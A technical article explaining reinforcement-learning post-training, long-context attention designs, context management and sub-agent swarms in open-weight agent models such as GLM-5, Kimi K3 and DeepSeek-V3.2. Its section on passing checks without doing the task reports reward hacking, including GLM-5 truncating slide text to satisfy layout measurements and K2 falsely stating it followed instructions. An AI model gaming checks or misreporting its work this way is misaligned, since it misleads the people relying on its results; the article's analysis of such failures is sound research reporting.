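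Developers can include some examples of error recovery in the recorded trajectories. For GLM-5, Zhipu kept the faulty steps in its trajectories but excluded them from the training loss, so the model learns to produce the correction but not the error that precedes it. Kuaishou collected programming-contest answers that its small model had got wrong, attached the error messages, and had stronger models write the corrections. But a model's mistakes change as it learns, and only new attempts show which ones it makes now. Reinforcement learning trains the model on those attempts.

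Kuaishou also found that removing recorded repairs that failed the tests barely changed its results. This suggests that the supervised stage taught the model how to approach a repair more than which repair is correct.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Most of these developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, or a close relative of it. ("Policy" is the technical term for a model seen as a rule for choosing actions.) The model attempts one task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A verifier gives each attempt i a reward r_i, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attempt's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

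A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. These updates apply only to tokens the model wrote. They exclude tool results, which are part of the conversation, because the model did not choose them.

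Suppose a model attempts the guesthouse booking task eight times. Two attempts check the rooms' features and move Ms Okafor to room 5, which is step-free and within her budget. The other six choose by price alone and put her in a room with stairs. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

All eight attempts began by looking up her booking. Training raises the probability of that call twice with a weight of 1.73 and lowers it six times with a weight of 0.58, so the changes cancel out if the attempts are equally long. The remaining effect comes from what differs between the successes and the failures, here the decision to check a room's features, and nobody has to label that step as important.

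| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | The same without dividing by std(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 and −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 and −0.875 |

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, so developers discard tasks that their model never solves. Kuaishou kept only contest problems that its model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to rare outcomes, such as a single success on a hard task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a variant, shown in the last column of the table, that subtracts the mean but skips this division.

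An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, called a critic. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the critic would need.

### The clipped objective

Developers often use one batch of attempts for several small updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts, and a large change based on old attempts can ruin it. GRPO therefore limits each change. Training maximises this objective:

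J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/N_i) Σ_t ( min( w_i,t · A_i , clip(w_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · D_KL ) ]

w_i,t = π_θ(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) / π_old(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the model's parameters, which training adjusts |
| E | the average over tasks and over groups of attempts |
| q | the task |
| G | the number of attempts in the group |
| o_i and N_i | attempt i, and the number of tokens the model wrote in it |
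| o_i,t and o_i,<t | token t of attempt i, and everything before that token |
| π_θ and π_old | the probabilities under the current model and under the version that made the attempts |
| w_i,t | the ratio of those two probabilities for one token |
| A_i | the advantage of attempt i |
| clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) | w itself, or the nearer limit if w lies outside the two limits |
| ε | how far the ratio may move before the clip takes effect |
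| D_KL | a measure of how far the current model has moved from a fixed reference model, π_ref |
| β | the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model |

If the old model chose a token with probability 0.10 and ε is 0.2, raising that probability above 0.12 in a successful attempt does not increase the objective further. In a failed attempt, lowering it below 0.08 brings no further gain. The probability can move further only after the model makes new attempts.

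Developers adjust these settings. When training GLM-5 on reasoning problems, Zhipu used groups of 32 attempts, let the ratio rise by up to 0.28 but fall by no more than 0.2, and removed the penalty. DeepSeek kept the penalty but found that weakening or removing it sometimes improved results in mathematics.

Moonshot used a different formula for Kimi K2, also built on the group average. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, training minimises the average of

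( r_i − mean(r) − τ · log( π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q) ) )²

The square is zero when the logarithm equals (r_i − mean(r))/τ, so a larger τ means smaller changes in probability. In the guesthouse example, each success should become e^(0.75/τ) times as probable as before, and each failure e^(−0.25/τ) times as probable.

### One reward for hundreds of decisions

In a short task, comparing attempts shows which steps matter. In a task with 300 tool calls, the attempts soon diverge and may never return to the same situation, so the training updates to individual steps no longer cancel out. Training makes pointless searches more likely if the attempt that included them succeeded, and makes 289 sound steps less likely if an error at step 290 caused the attempt to fail. These mistakes average out over many attempts, since pointless searches also occur in failures, but long attempts are slow and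 expensive to collect. Each pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, regardless of the attempt's length.

Because of the factor 1/N_i, each token in a failed attempt of 50,000 tokens gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a failed attempt of 5,000 tokens, so the formula does less to discourage long-winded failures. Kuaishou instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, which gives every token the same weight.

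Kuaishou also rewarded single steps in tasks where it knew the correct sequence of calls. The model received a reward of 1 for its next call only if the tool's name and every argument matched the known answer. This provides feedback throughout the attempt, but it suits only tasks with one correct sequence of calls. In the guesthouse example, an agent could sensibly check the rooms before looking up the booking, and exact matching would mark that as an error.

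A critic can also assign credit to individual steps by estimating the expected reward at each point in an attempt. A step earns credit if the estimate rises after it. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer's terminal, gives the reward only at an attempt's last token but calculates a separate advantage for every token using generalized advantage estimation. This method requires training a critic, which GRPO does not, and the credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

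### Slow attempts

Agent tasks differ greatly in how long they take. Suppose 32 attempts start together on equal shares of the hardware. If 31 finish in ten minutes and the last takes two hours, waiting for it leaves 89 percent of the capacity idle over those two hours.

Moonshot trained K2 by alternating between generating attempts and updating the model on the same machines. It paused attempts that were taking too long and resumed them in the next round. Transferring the updated parameters for use in generating new attempts took less than 30 seconds.

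With GLM-4.5, Zhipu introduced slime, a reinforcement learning framework that separates generating attempts from updating the model. It trained agents by rewarding final outcomes and repeatedly feeding the improved model's own outputs back into training. For GLM-5, Zhipu made agent training fully asynchronous. One set of processors generates attempts continuously. When enough have accumulated, they go as a batch to a second set, which updates the model and sends back new weights at regular intervals. A central program runs more than 1,000 attempts at once and balances the different kinds of task.

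Much of slime's design concerns the slowest attempts. It reads long conversation histories and writes new tokens on separate hardware, so that one agent's long history does not delay the others. Each generation server regularly signals that it is working, and slime removes any that stop signaling and sends their work elsewhere. Kuaishou compared separate and shared hardware on 64 processors and found separate hardware about 32 percent more efficient.

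The scale has since grown. The abstract of Moonshot's K3 report, on Hugging Face, describes reinforcement learning on agent attempts of up to a million tokens, with saved states for both the attempt and its sandbox. Moonshot ran this training in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

### Attempts by an outdated model

In asynchronous training, the model may go through several updates while an attempt is still running, so different versions write different parts of it. Calculating the ratio w_i,t requires each token's probability under the version that wrote it. Storing every old version is impractical, so Zhipu saves each token's probability when the token is generated and uses that.

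Zhipu also clips more strictly, ignoring any token whose probability ratio has left the permitted range on either side. In the standard objective, clipping stops a token from affecting the update only when its probability has already moved too far in the direction the advantage pushes it. Zhipu also discards attempts that began too many model versions ago, and attempts that ended because the sandbox crashed, which would otherwise penalise the model for a hardware fault. If more than half the group remains, Zhipu fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts. Otherwise, it discards the whole group.

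Saving an attempt as text can corrupt it. A model may write "unhappy" as two tokens, while a program that converts the text back into tokens produces one. Training would then adjust a token that the model never chose. *T1* calls this token drift, and Zhipu avoids it by storing the original token numbers.

DeepSeek added four stabilising steps to GRPO for V3.2:

- **Masking outdated failures.** If an attempt failed and the current model has become much less likely to produce it, training ignores it. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes and that mistakes it would hardly make any more can mislead it. Outdated successes still count.
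- **Keeping the routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical differences between the generation software and the training software can send the same token to different experts. Training would then adjust parameters that had no part in the choice. DeepSeek records which experts the model used and forces the same ones in training, a step it calls crucial.
- **Keeping the sampling mask.** During generation, the software often excludes very improbable tokens. If that leaves two tokens with original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the model picks the first with probability 0.67. Training software that ignores the exclusion still assumes 0.6, so the ratio is 0.9 before the model has learned anything. DeepSeek applies the same exclusions in training.
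- **Correcting the penalty.** The usual estimate of D_KL becomes enormous for a token that the current model finds far less probable than the reference model does. At a thousandth of the reference probability, the estimate is about 992. DeepSeek multiplies it by w_i,t, which brings it down to about 1 if the old model agreed with the reference.

Zhipu had a similar problem with GLM-5's attention mechanism, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens to read. Performance collapsed within a few training steps when the mechanism used fast selection software that did not always select the same tokens for the same input. Switching to slower software that always made the same selection solved the problem.

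For its Qwen3 models, Alibaba used a GRPO variant called group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). It replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole attempt, so a jump in one token's ratio has little effect. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such whole-sequence ratios for mixture-of-experts models. That design makes the large open-weight agents cheap to run, but it is part of the reason they need these extra techniques. For someone with a single server of eight H100 processors, the guide advises training an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model rather than a 30-billion mixture of experts, because the smaller model trains more stably.

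### Rewards for work without a test

A test can show whether a software repair works but not whether an essay is good, so for creative writing and open questions, Moonshot had K2 judge its own answers. The model writes several responses, then compares them in pairs against rubrics and ranks them. Some rubrics state general values, some target known ways of gaming the reward, and others were written by people for particular kinds of request.

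A model that grades itself could become biased toward its own habits. Moonshot therefore kept training the model as a judge during reinforcement learning, using attempts at tasks with checkable answers so that its judgments could be compared with the correct results. This assumes that skill at judging mathematics and code carries over to judging prose.

Other developers combine several kinds of reward. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards with a length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, it used a judging model with a separate rubric for each prompt. Zhipu combined fixed rules, which are precise but narrow, with trained models that output only a score and others that write out an evaluation. The score-only models are more consistent but easier to exploit.

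Moonshot sets a token limit for each type of task and penalises answers that exceed it. This length penalty matters for agents because long reasoning can use up their tokens before they act. When Kuaishou gave its agent recordings to a model already trained in long reasoning, the model used up its 64,000-token limit on reasoning before it called a tool, and nearly all the scores fell to zero.

Office work often has no test either, and developers increasingly grade it with rubrics. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with people on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. The paper's own judge reached an F1 score of 0.864, and the best existing judge reached 0.852 at five times the cost. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of fulfilled criteria that it passes. If the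 two shares are equal, about one in seven of the criteria that the better judge passes was not met. That error rate may be acceptable for ranking models, but over thousands of attempts in training, a model can learn to exploit the criteria that the judge marks too generously.

Some researchers try to find such weaknesses in advance. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that the order and presentation of answers sway judging models. It tests a reward on counterexamples, accepts a repair only if earlier cases still come out right, and then freezes the reward. *AutoGym* (2026) uses separate judges for the result and the method, so a right answer earns less if the method was weak, and a sound method earns some reward even if the answer is wrong. This also eases the problem of a single late reward, although it adds another judge that can be wrong.

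### Passing the check without doing the task

Under GRPO, a faulty verifier is especially harmful on tasks that the model cannot yet solve legitimately. If seven legitimate attempts fail and one passes by exploiting a gap in the verifier, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Training also makes the seven legitimate attempts slightly less likely. An exploit that the model finds once in a hundred attempts can therefore quickly become common.

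When Zhipu trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, part of the reward depended on measurements of the finished page, such as whether the content fitted. The model learned to satisfy these measurements by cutting off text that was too long and manipulating the spacing, which spoiled the slides. Zhipu changed the software that displays and measures the pages to prevent these tricks, but it does not state how often they occurred. The share of pages in the correct 16:9 format rose from 40 to 92 percent during the work. People also preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5 percent of comparisons, so the final gain was not just an artefact of the measurements.

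Moonshot anticipated that K2's output might falsely state that it had followed an instruction. It added a separate check for such statements, since a judge given only the model's account would score them as true.

Kuaishou's training curves show a case in which reward rose while skill fell. On software repairs, the reward rose slowly for about 40 steps, roughly one pass through the tasks. It then jumped, which on its own would have looked like unusually good progress, but performance on separate validation tasks began to fall. Kuaishou does not identify the cause. The model was starting to see the same tasks again, so memorised answers seem a likelier explanation than a trick for earning reward.

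### Combining separately trained skills

Training on one kind of task can damage another. Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, and found that later stages could erode earlier skills. Its last stage repairs this with on-policy distillation. The current model writes an answer, and an earlier version that was better at that kind of task evaluates every token. In the objective, the advantage becomes

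A_i,t = log( π_teacher(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) / π_θ(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) )

which is positive wherever the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does. The student thus practises in situations that its own choices led to, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of one verdict at the end. It needs no group for comparison, so one attempt per task is enough. The student can only get as far as its teachers, however.

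To build V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for six fields, including agentic coding and search, and used their outputs to train a single model. That model performed slightly worse than the specialists, and a final round of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent and general tasks together closed the gap. Kuaishou's later *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, in which five specialists are merged by on-policy distillation.

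### What more training bought

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million processor hours to train. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training, which followed pre-training and the extension of the context window, took only 5,000 of those hours, or about 0.2 percent of the pre-training time. A year later, DeepSeek named insufficient post-training as one reason why open models lagged on hard tasks, and it spent more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost on post-training V3.2. These figures somewhat exaggerate the increase, because V3 also learned from the outputs of R1 models, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude the training of those models. If the 10 percent refers to V3's pre-training, it comes to at least 266,000 hours, or about 530,000 dollars at the rental price of 2 dollars an hour that DeepSeek uses in its report.

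Kuaishou published results for its 8-billion-parameter model after each stage. The two τ-bench columns are simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's release without reasoning | 8.0 | 35.7 | 12.0 |
| Kuaishou's model after supervised fine-tuning | 38.2 | 54.8 | 32.0 |
| After reinforcement learning and merging | 39.4 | 56.7 | 41.5 |

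Most of the gain came from imitation. The software specialist's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 38.2 to 40.4 percent after reinforcement learning. With 500 issues, chance alone can easily move a score by 2 points, so this gain is barely distinguishable from none. The airline score rose by a more convincing 9.5 points. Kuaishou then merged the specialists into one model, which scored 39.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 71.5 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It also tried training a single model on tool use and software repair together. That model scored 39.6 percent and 70.8 on the same benchmarks, and neither skill helped the other.

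Kuaishou's experiment shows how little a short run of reinforcement learning adds to a skill the model has already learned well by imitation. Its model had already imitated stronger models on tens of thousands of repairs, and its validation results began to fall after about 40 steps of reinforcement learning. These figures therefore don't necessarily contradict the finding of Lyu and colleagues that a small model learned much more from its own attempts than from imitation. The experiment also doesn't show what a long run on varied tasks would do. DeepSeek, by comparison, trained V3.2 for thousands of steps.

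Kimi K3.1 Pro is a closer test of that. Moonshot started from the finished K3 and gave it much more post-training, with joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi site reports gains in every field and says that each addition of computing power brought stable, predictable returns. On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent, which means about 12 percent fewer failures than K3. The two models have the same size and design, so the extra training is the likely cause. Moonshot has not said how much computation it used, so outsiders cannot work out what the extra training cost or how much more of it would help.

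## How a model keeps track of a long task

An agent's memory of a task is the record that its harness sends back to the model at every step, and tool results usually make up most of it. According to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Kimi K2 Thinking can make up to 300 tool calls in one task. Its context window holds 256,000 tokens, so a task with 300 calls has an average of about 850 tokens for each call, including the reasoning before it and the result. That is enough for a short list of search results but not for a long web page or source file.

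The following estimates for a task of 300 calls use assumed round numbers:

| Kind of work | Reasoning and call (tokens per step) | Result (tokens per step) | Record after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short database lookups | 200 | 300 | 150,000 |
| Mixed searching and coding | 500 | 1,500 | 600,000 |
| Reading long pages or files | 500 | 5,000 | 1.65 million |

Only the first of these records fits into K2 Thinking's context window, and the third is too long even for Kimi K3's. For the middle record, the harness sends about 90 million tokens over the whole task. At launch, Moonshot announced K3 prices of $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million input tokens that its servers have already processed. At those prices, the input would cost about $270 without any reuse and about $50 with the 90 percent reuse that Moonshot reports for coding.

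### Why length causes trouble

A language model connects tokens to each other in its attention layers. Each of these layers turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the newest token's query against the key of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The server keeps the earlier keys and values in memory, called the KV cache, so that it does not have to recompute them.

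A longer record takes more memory and more computation. Each token lengthens the cache and adds a key to compare with every later query. Processing a record of 600,000 tokens takes about 180 billion comparisons per attention head, a hundred times as many as a record of 60,000.

A model can miss an early fact even if it is still in the context window. Suppose the one relevant token has an attention score 10 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Its attention weight is then e^10 / (e^10 + n), where n is the number of other tokens. With 10,000 others, the relevant token gets 69 percent of the weight, but with a million it gets 2 percent. Real models do much better because they have many attention layers and can learn larger differences in score. But the example shows why a model that finds a fact easily in a short record may miss it in a long one.

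### Reasoning between tool calls

DeepSeek-R1 did all its reasoning before it answered, but agents need to reason again after each tool result. This pattern is called interleaved thinking. K2 Thinking solved one advanced probability problem by alternating between reasoning and tool use over 23 steps.

This reasoning takes up space, so developers have to decide how long to keep it. DeepSeek-R1 deleted it when the next round of messages arrived. That saves tokens in a conversation, but DeepSeek found it wasteful for agents, because the model had to reason through the whole problem again after every tool call. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore keeps the reasoning while only tool results are arriving and deletes it when the user sends a new message. The tool calls and their results stay in the record.

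| Model | What happens to earlier reasoning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The harness deletes it at the next round of messages |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | The harness keeps it between tool calls and deletes it at a new user message |
| Kimi K2.6 | The user can choose to keep it across turns |
| Kimi K3 | The harness must always return it |

DeepSeek's rule fails in harnesses that present tool results as user messages, as Roo Code and Terminus do. Every result looks like a new request, so the model loses its reasoning at each step. DeepSeek recommends switching reasoning off in such harnesses, which can lower the model's scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer's terminal, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 46.4 percent with reasoning in the Claude Code harness and 39.3 percent without reasoning in Terminus. The harness probably explains little of the difference, since the model scored 37.1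 percent in Claude Code without reasoning. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, reasoning added only one point.

Kimi K3 depends more heavily on its earlier reasoning. In an example on its Hugging Face page, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives only the first three. The user then asks for the other two. If the harness has deleted the reasoning, the model has to invent them. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness does not return all of the reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. It has not published measurements of how much worse the output gets. The problem could be hard to notice in an agent that runs unattended, because the model may still produce valid tool calls with a badly matched harness.

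Keeping all of a model's reasoning is practical only if the model does not write too much of it. K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens on the tests in the index of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex used 77 million. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 often rechecks its work unnecessarily and exceeds its 128,000-token window as a result. For later models, Moonshot developed a training method that alternates between two phases. In one, a correct answer to a problem that the model already solves often enough earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. In the other, there is no budget. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the model of the same name, states that the method cut K2 Thinking's output by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss in performance.

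### Reading only part of the record

DeepSeek reduced the cost of attention by having each token read only a selection of the earlier ones. V3.2 adds a small component, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t:

I_t,s = Σ_j w_t,j · ReLU( q_t,j · k_s )

Here q_t,j and k_s are the indexer's own short queries and keys, j indexes a few parallel sets of queries, and w_t,j is the weight of each set. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about one token in 64 at the end of a full window.

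The main attention computation therefore grows with L·k instead of L², where L is the length of the record and k is 2,048. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes much less computation than in the main attention. The design saves hardly any memory, because the indexer may select different entries for the next token and the server must therefore keep the whole cache.

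DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model. It first trained the indexer alone, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor, which used full attention. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents, so the selection does not seem to discard much that matters at those lengths.

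### Replacing the record with a fixed-size summary

In 69 of the 93 attention layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model keeps fixed-size tables of numbers instead of storing past tokens. Each head, one of the parallel units in a layer, has one 128 by 128 table and updates it with every token. The table stays the same size however long the record gets. Moonshot calls this Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). It is a form of linear attention, so called because the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the record.

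The update has three steps, which codepointer traces in the published code:

S′ = Diag(α_t) · S_(t−1)

S_t = S′ + β_t · k_t · ( v_t − S′ᵀ k_t )ᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

S is the table, and q_t, k_t and v_t are the token's query, key and value. The first line scales down each of the table's 128 rows at its own rate, given in α_t. The second looks up what the table currently returns for the new key and corrects it towards the new value with strength β_t. The third reads out the table's output for the query.

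Suppose the table returns 4 for the key "Ms Okafor's room", and a new token gives the value as 5. If nothing has faded and β_t is 1, KDA returns 5 from then on. If β_t is 0.5, it returns 4.5, which is neither the old room number nor the new one. Simpler forms of linear attention add new values to old ones and would return 9. Similar keys can also interfere with each other's values, because a table with 128 rows cannot keep more than 128 keys fully separate.

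A fixed-size table cannot reliably return an exact booking number from half a million tokens ago. K3 therefore uses full attention in its other 24 layers, which limits the memory saving to a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9. SGLang, a model-serving software project, gives the cache as 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used full attention. For a full window, that is about 29 gigabytes instead of 112. The tables also add a fixed amount of memory for each conversation, which codepointer calculates makes the design use more memory than full attention below about 2,900 tokens.

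Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried the design on a 48-billion-parameter model in *Kimi Linear*. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, at a million tokens the design cut the cache by up to 75 percent and made output up to six times faster. Short tasks gain much less. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention becomes faster at about 8,000 tokens.

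The fixed table makes it harder to reuse earlier computation, which agents depend on. With full attention, the server can keep the cached entries for any unchanged beginning of a record. With KDA, the server overwrites the table at every token and cannot undo the updates. The solution, described in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), is to save copies of the tables at intervals and recompute from the nearest copy. One set of tables takes about 54 megabytes on each of eight processors, as much as the cache for 2,000 tokens, so the server can keep only a few sets. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) calls this the hardest part of serving the model. Saving copies works well as long as the harness only adds to the end of the record.

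Other developers have adopted both ideas. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention and that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 mixes full attention with Gated DeltaNet, a relative of KDA that fades the whole table at one rate. Raschka adds that such layers retrieve specific content less precisely than full attention, which is why Alibaba kept some full-attention layers. KDA's separate rates seem to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

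### Shortening the record

Some tasks produce more text than even a large context window can hold. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* describes a demonstration in which K2.6 spent over 12 hours rewriting a program that runs a small language model, and made the program about 13 times faster. K2.6 made more than 4,000 tool calls along the way. Its context window holds 256,000 tokens, or fewer than 64 per call, so the window could not have held the full record by the end.

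DeepSeek compared several ways of continuing a task that exceeds the model's context window, using BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take long web searches to answer. More than 20 percent of V3.2's attempts exceeded its window. When an attempt had used 80 percent of the window, the harness either summarised the record and restarted from the summary, deleted the oldest 75 percent of the tool calls, or deleted all of them.

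| Model and method | BrowseComp score (percent) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no management | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, summaries | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, deleting all tool calls | 67.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, no management | 60.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, deleting all tool calls | 74.9 |

Surprisingly, deleting everything worked better than summarizing it. One likely reason is that a summary carries forward a mistaken line of search, while an agent that starts afresh may try a better one. Part of the gain also comes from extra work rather than better memory. With summaries, V3.2 took 364 steps on average. DeepSeek got a score similar to the one with deletion by running several independent attempts and choosing the one with the fewest steps, but this took far more steps in total.

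These results apply to questions with one short answer, where the main harm from forgetting a failed search is having to repeat it. In other tasks, an agent must remember that it promised a customer a refund or was told not to touch a certain folder. Deleting part of the record can also slow the next step, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first change.

Agents can preserve important facts by writing them to a file. The file stays on disk when the harness clears the record, and the agent can read it again with the tools it already has. A typical note lists the goal, the decisions made so far, and the remaining work. In software work, the project itself serves as a partial memory, since the edited code is still there and the agent can rerun the tests. Notes help only to the extent that the agent records what it will need later and rereads them. DeepSeek's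 comparison did not include note files, so it does not show how much they help.

### How much of a million-token window is usable

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use a fact at the beginning as well as one near the end. The best test would be to ask the model the same questions at increasing input lengths, up to the limit. Independent testers do not seem to have published such results for K3.

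The available long-document scores come from AA-LCR, which gives the model roughly 100,000 tokens of documents per question, a tenth of what K3 and GLM-5.2 accept. K3 scores 74.7 percent, GLM-5.2 scores 71.3, and the closed models in Moonshot's comparison score between 67.7 and 74.3, so the open-weight models are level with the closed ones on this test.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines the evidence behind K3's context window. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that absorbs a large share of the attention weight regardless of its content. Earlier research showed that adding a gate to the attention layers cuts the first token's share from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, but those measurements stop at 128,000 tokens. K3's full-attention layers have such a gate. Moonshot's report covers contexts of up to a million tokens but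 gives only benchmark scores, so it does not show whether the gate still reduces the first token's share at that length.

Moonshot reports that K3 scored 90.4 percent on BrowseComp with the full window and no management, and 91.2 percent when the harness condensed the record at 300,000 tokens. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the full window showed no measurable benefit or harm compared with a well-managed one less than a third of the size. A user could set the same limit and save most of the memory the full window would need.

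### Dividing the work among sub-agents

A harness can also keep each record short by splitting the task. In the "agent swarm" mode that Moonshot introduced with K2.5, a coordinator creates sub-agents, gives each a part of the job, and receives only their results. The pages a sub-agent reads never enter the coordinator's record. The Decoder describes a demonstration in which K2.5 had to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. It created 100 sub-agents that searched at the same time, then combined their findings in one table.

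Moonshot trained the coordinator by reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents frozen as copies of an earlier version of the model. If both had learned together, a failed task would not have shown whether the coordinator had divided the work badly or a sub-agent had done its part badly. The reward had three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures success on the whole task. The first term rewards the creation of sub-agents, because an untrained coordinator tends to do everything itself, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. On its own, this term would lead to the opposite failure, in which the coordinator creates many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. The second term counters that by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents finish. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only r_perf in the reward.

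It also limited the length of each attempt by its critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t )

The step count for each stage is the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the coordinator spends one step assigning jobs that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the same 52 steps of work into jobs of 18, 17 and 17 reduces the count to 19. The coordinator therefore benefits from dividing work evenly, and extra sub-agents help only if they shorten the longest job.

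On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup grew as the target score rose. Its final score was also higher, at 79.0 against 72.7. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4 percent. Moonshot compares this with 60.6 percent for a single agent without context management, but a single agent that deleted its old tool calls scored 74.9 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the records short, which is possible without a swarm.

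Moonshot says K2.6 raised the limits from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. If all 300 take part, each has about 13 steps on average, enough for a small task but not a long investigation. The K2.6 coordinator also reassigns work when a sub-agent fails or stalls.

On Moonshot's internal test, accuracy rose from 41.6 to 58.3 percent, almost as large a gain as on BrowseComp. Moonshot designed the test's tasks to reward splitting up the work. They consist of broad searches, bulk downloads, reading over 100 documents, and writing very long texts. Moonshot's published swarm results do not include software repair, where the parts depend on each other. If one sub-agent renames a function while another writes code that calls it by the old name, both can finish their jobs and the program will still fail. Someone then has to find the conflict, but the coordinator has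 received only the two sub-agents' reports.

Critical steps measure waiting time but not total computation, which a swarm may well increase. Moonshot can spread the sub-agents over a large data centre, but on a private server they share the same processors and memory, so the time saved depends on how many the server can run at once.

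## What it takes to run the models on one's own machines

A machine can run a language model at a useful speed only if the whole model fits into fast memory, usually that of its graphics processors (GPUs). The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

and the server needs more memory for the KV cache, which holds the record of the conversation, and for its own software. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for unquantized weights, gpt-oss-20b needs 20.9 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 41.8 GB. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured the same figure on an H100 data-centre GPU before the model had read any input.

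OpenAI publishes the model in a smaller form, with the experts stored at 4.25 bits per parameter and everything else at 16. The 19.12 billion parameters in the experts take 10.2 GB and the remaining 1.8 billion take 3.6 GB, for a published file of 13.8 GB. OpenAI switched to this format during post-training, so the 4-bit file was not compressed from a better finished model.

Each token of the record adds a key and a value to the KV cache in every full-attention layer:

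bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Running gpt-oss-20b takes memory for the model's weights and for its key-value cache, which stores data about earlier tokens. Half of the model's 24 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so only the other 12 need more cache as the text gets longer. With 8 key-value heads of size 64 and 2 bytes per number, those 12 layers use 24,576 bytes per token, or 3.2 GB for the full window of 131,072 tokens. A machine with 16 GB of memory, the minimum OpenAI gives, can therefore run the model with a shorter window, while a 24 GB graphics card has room for the full one.

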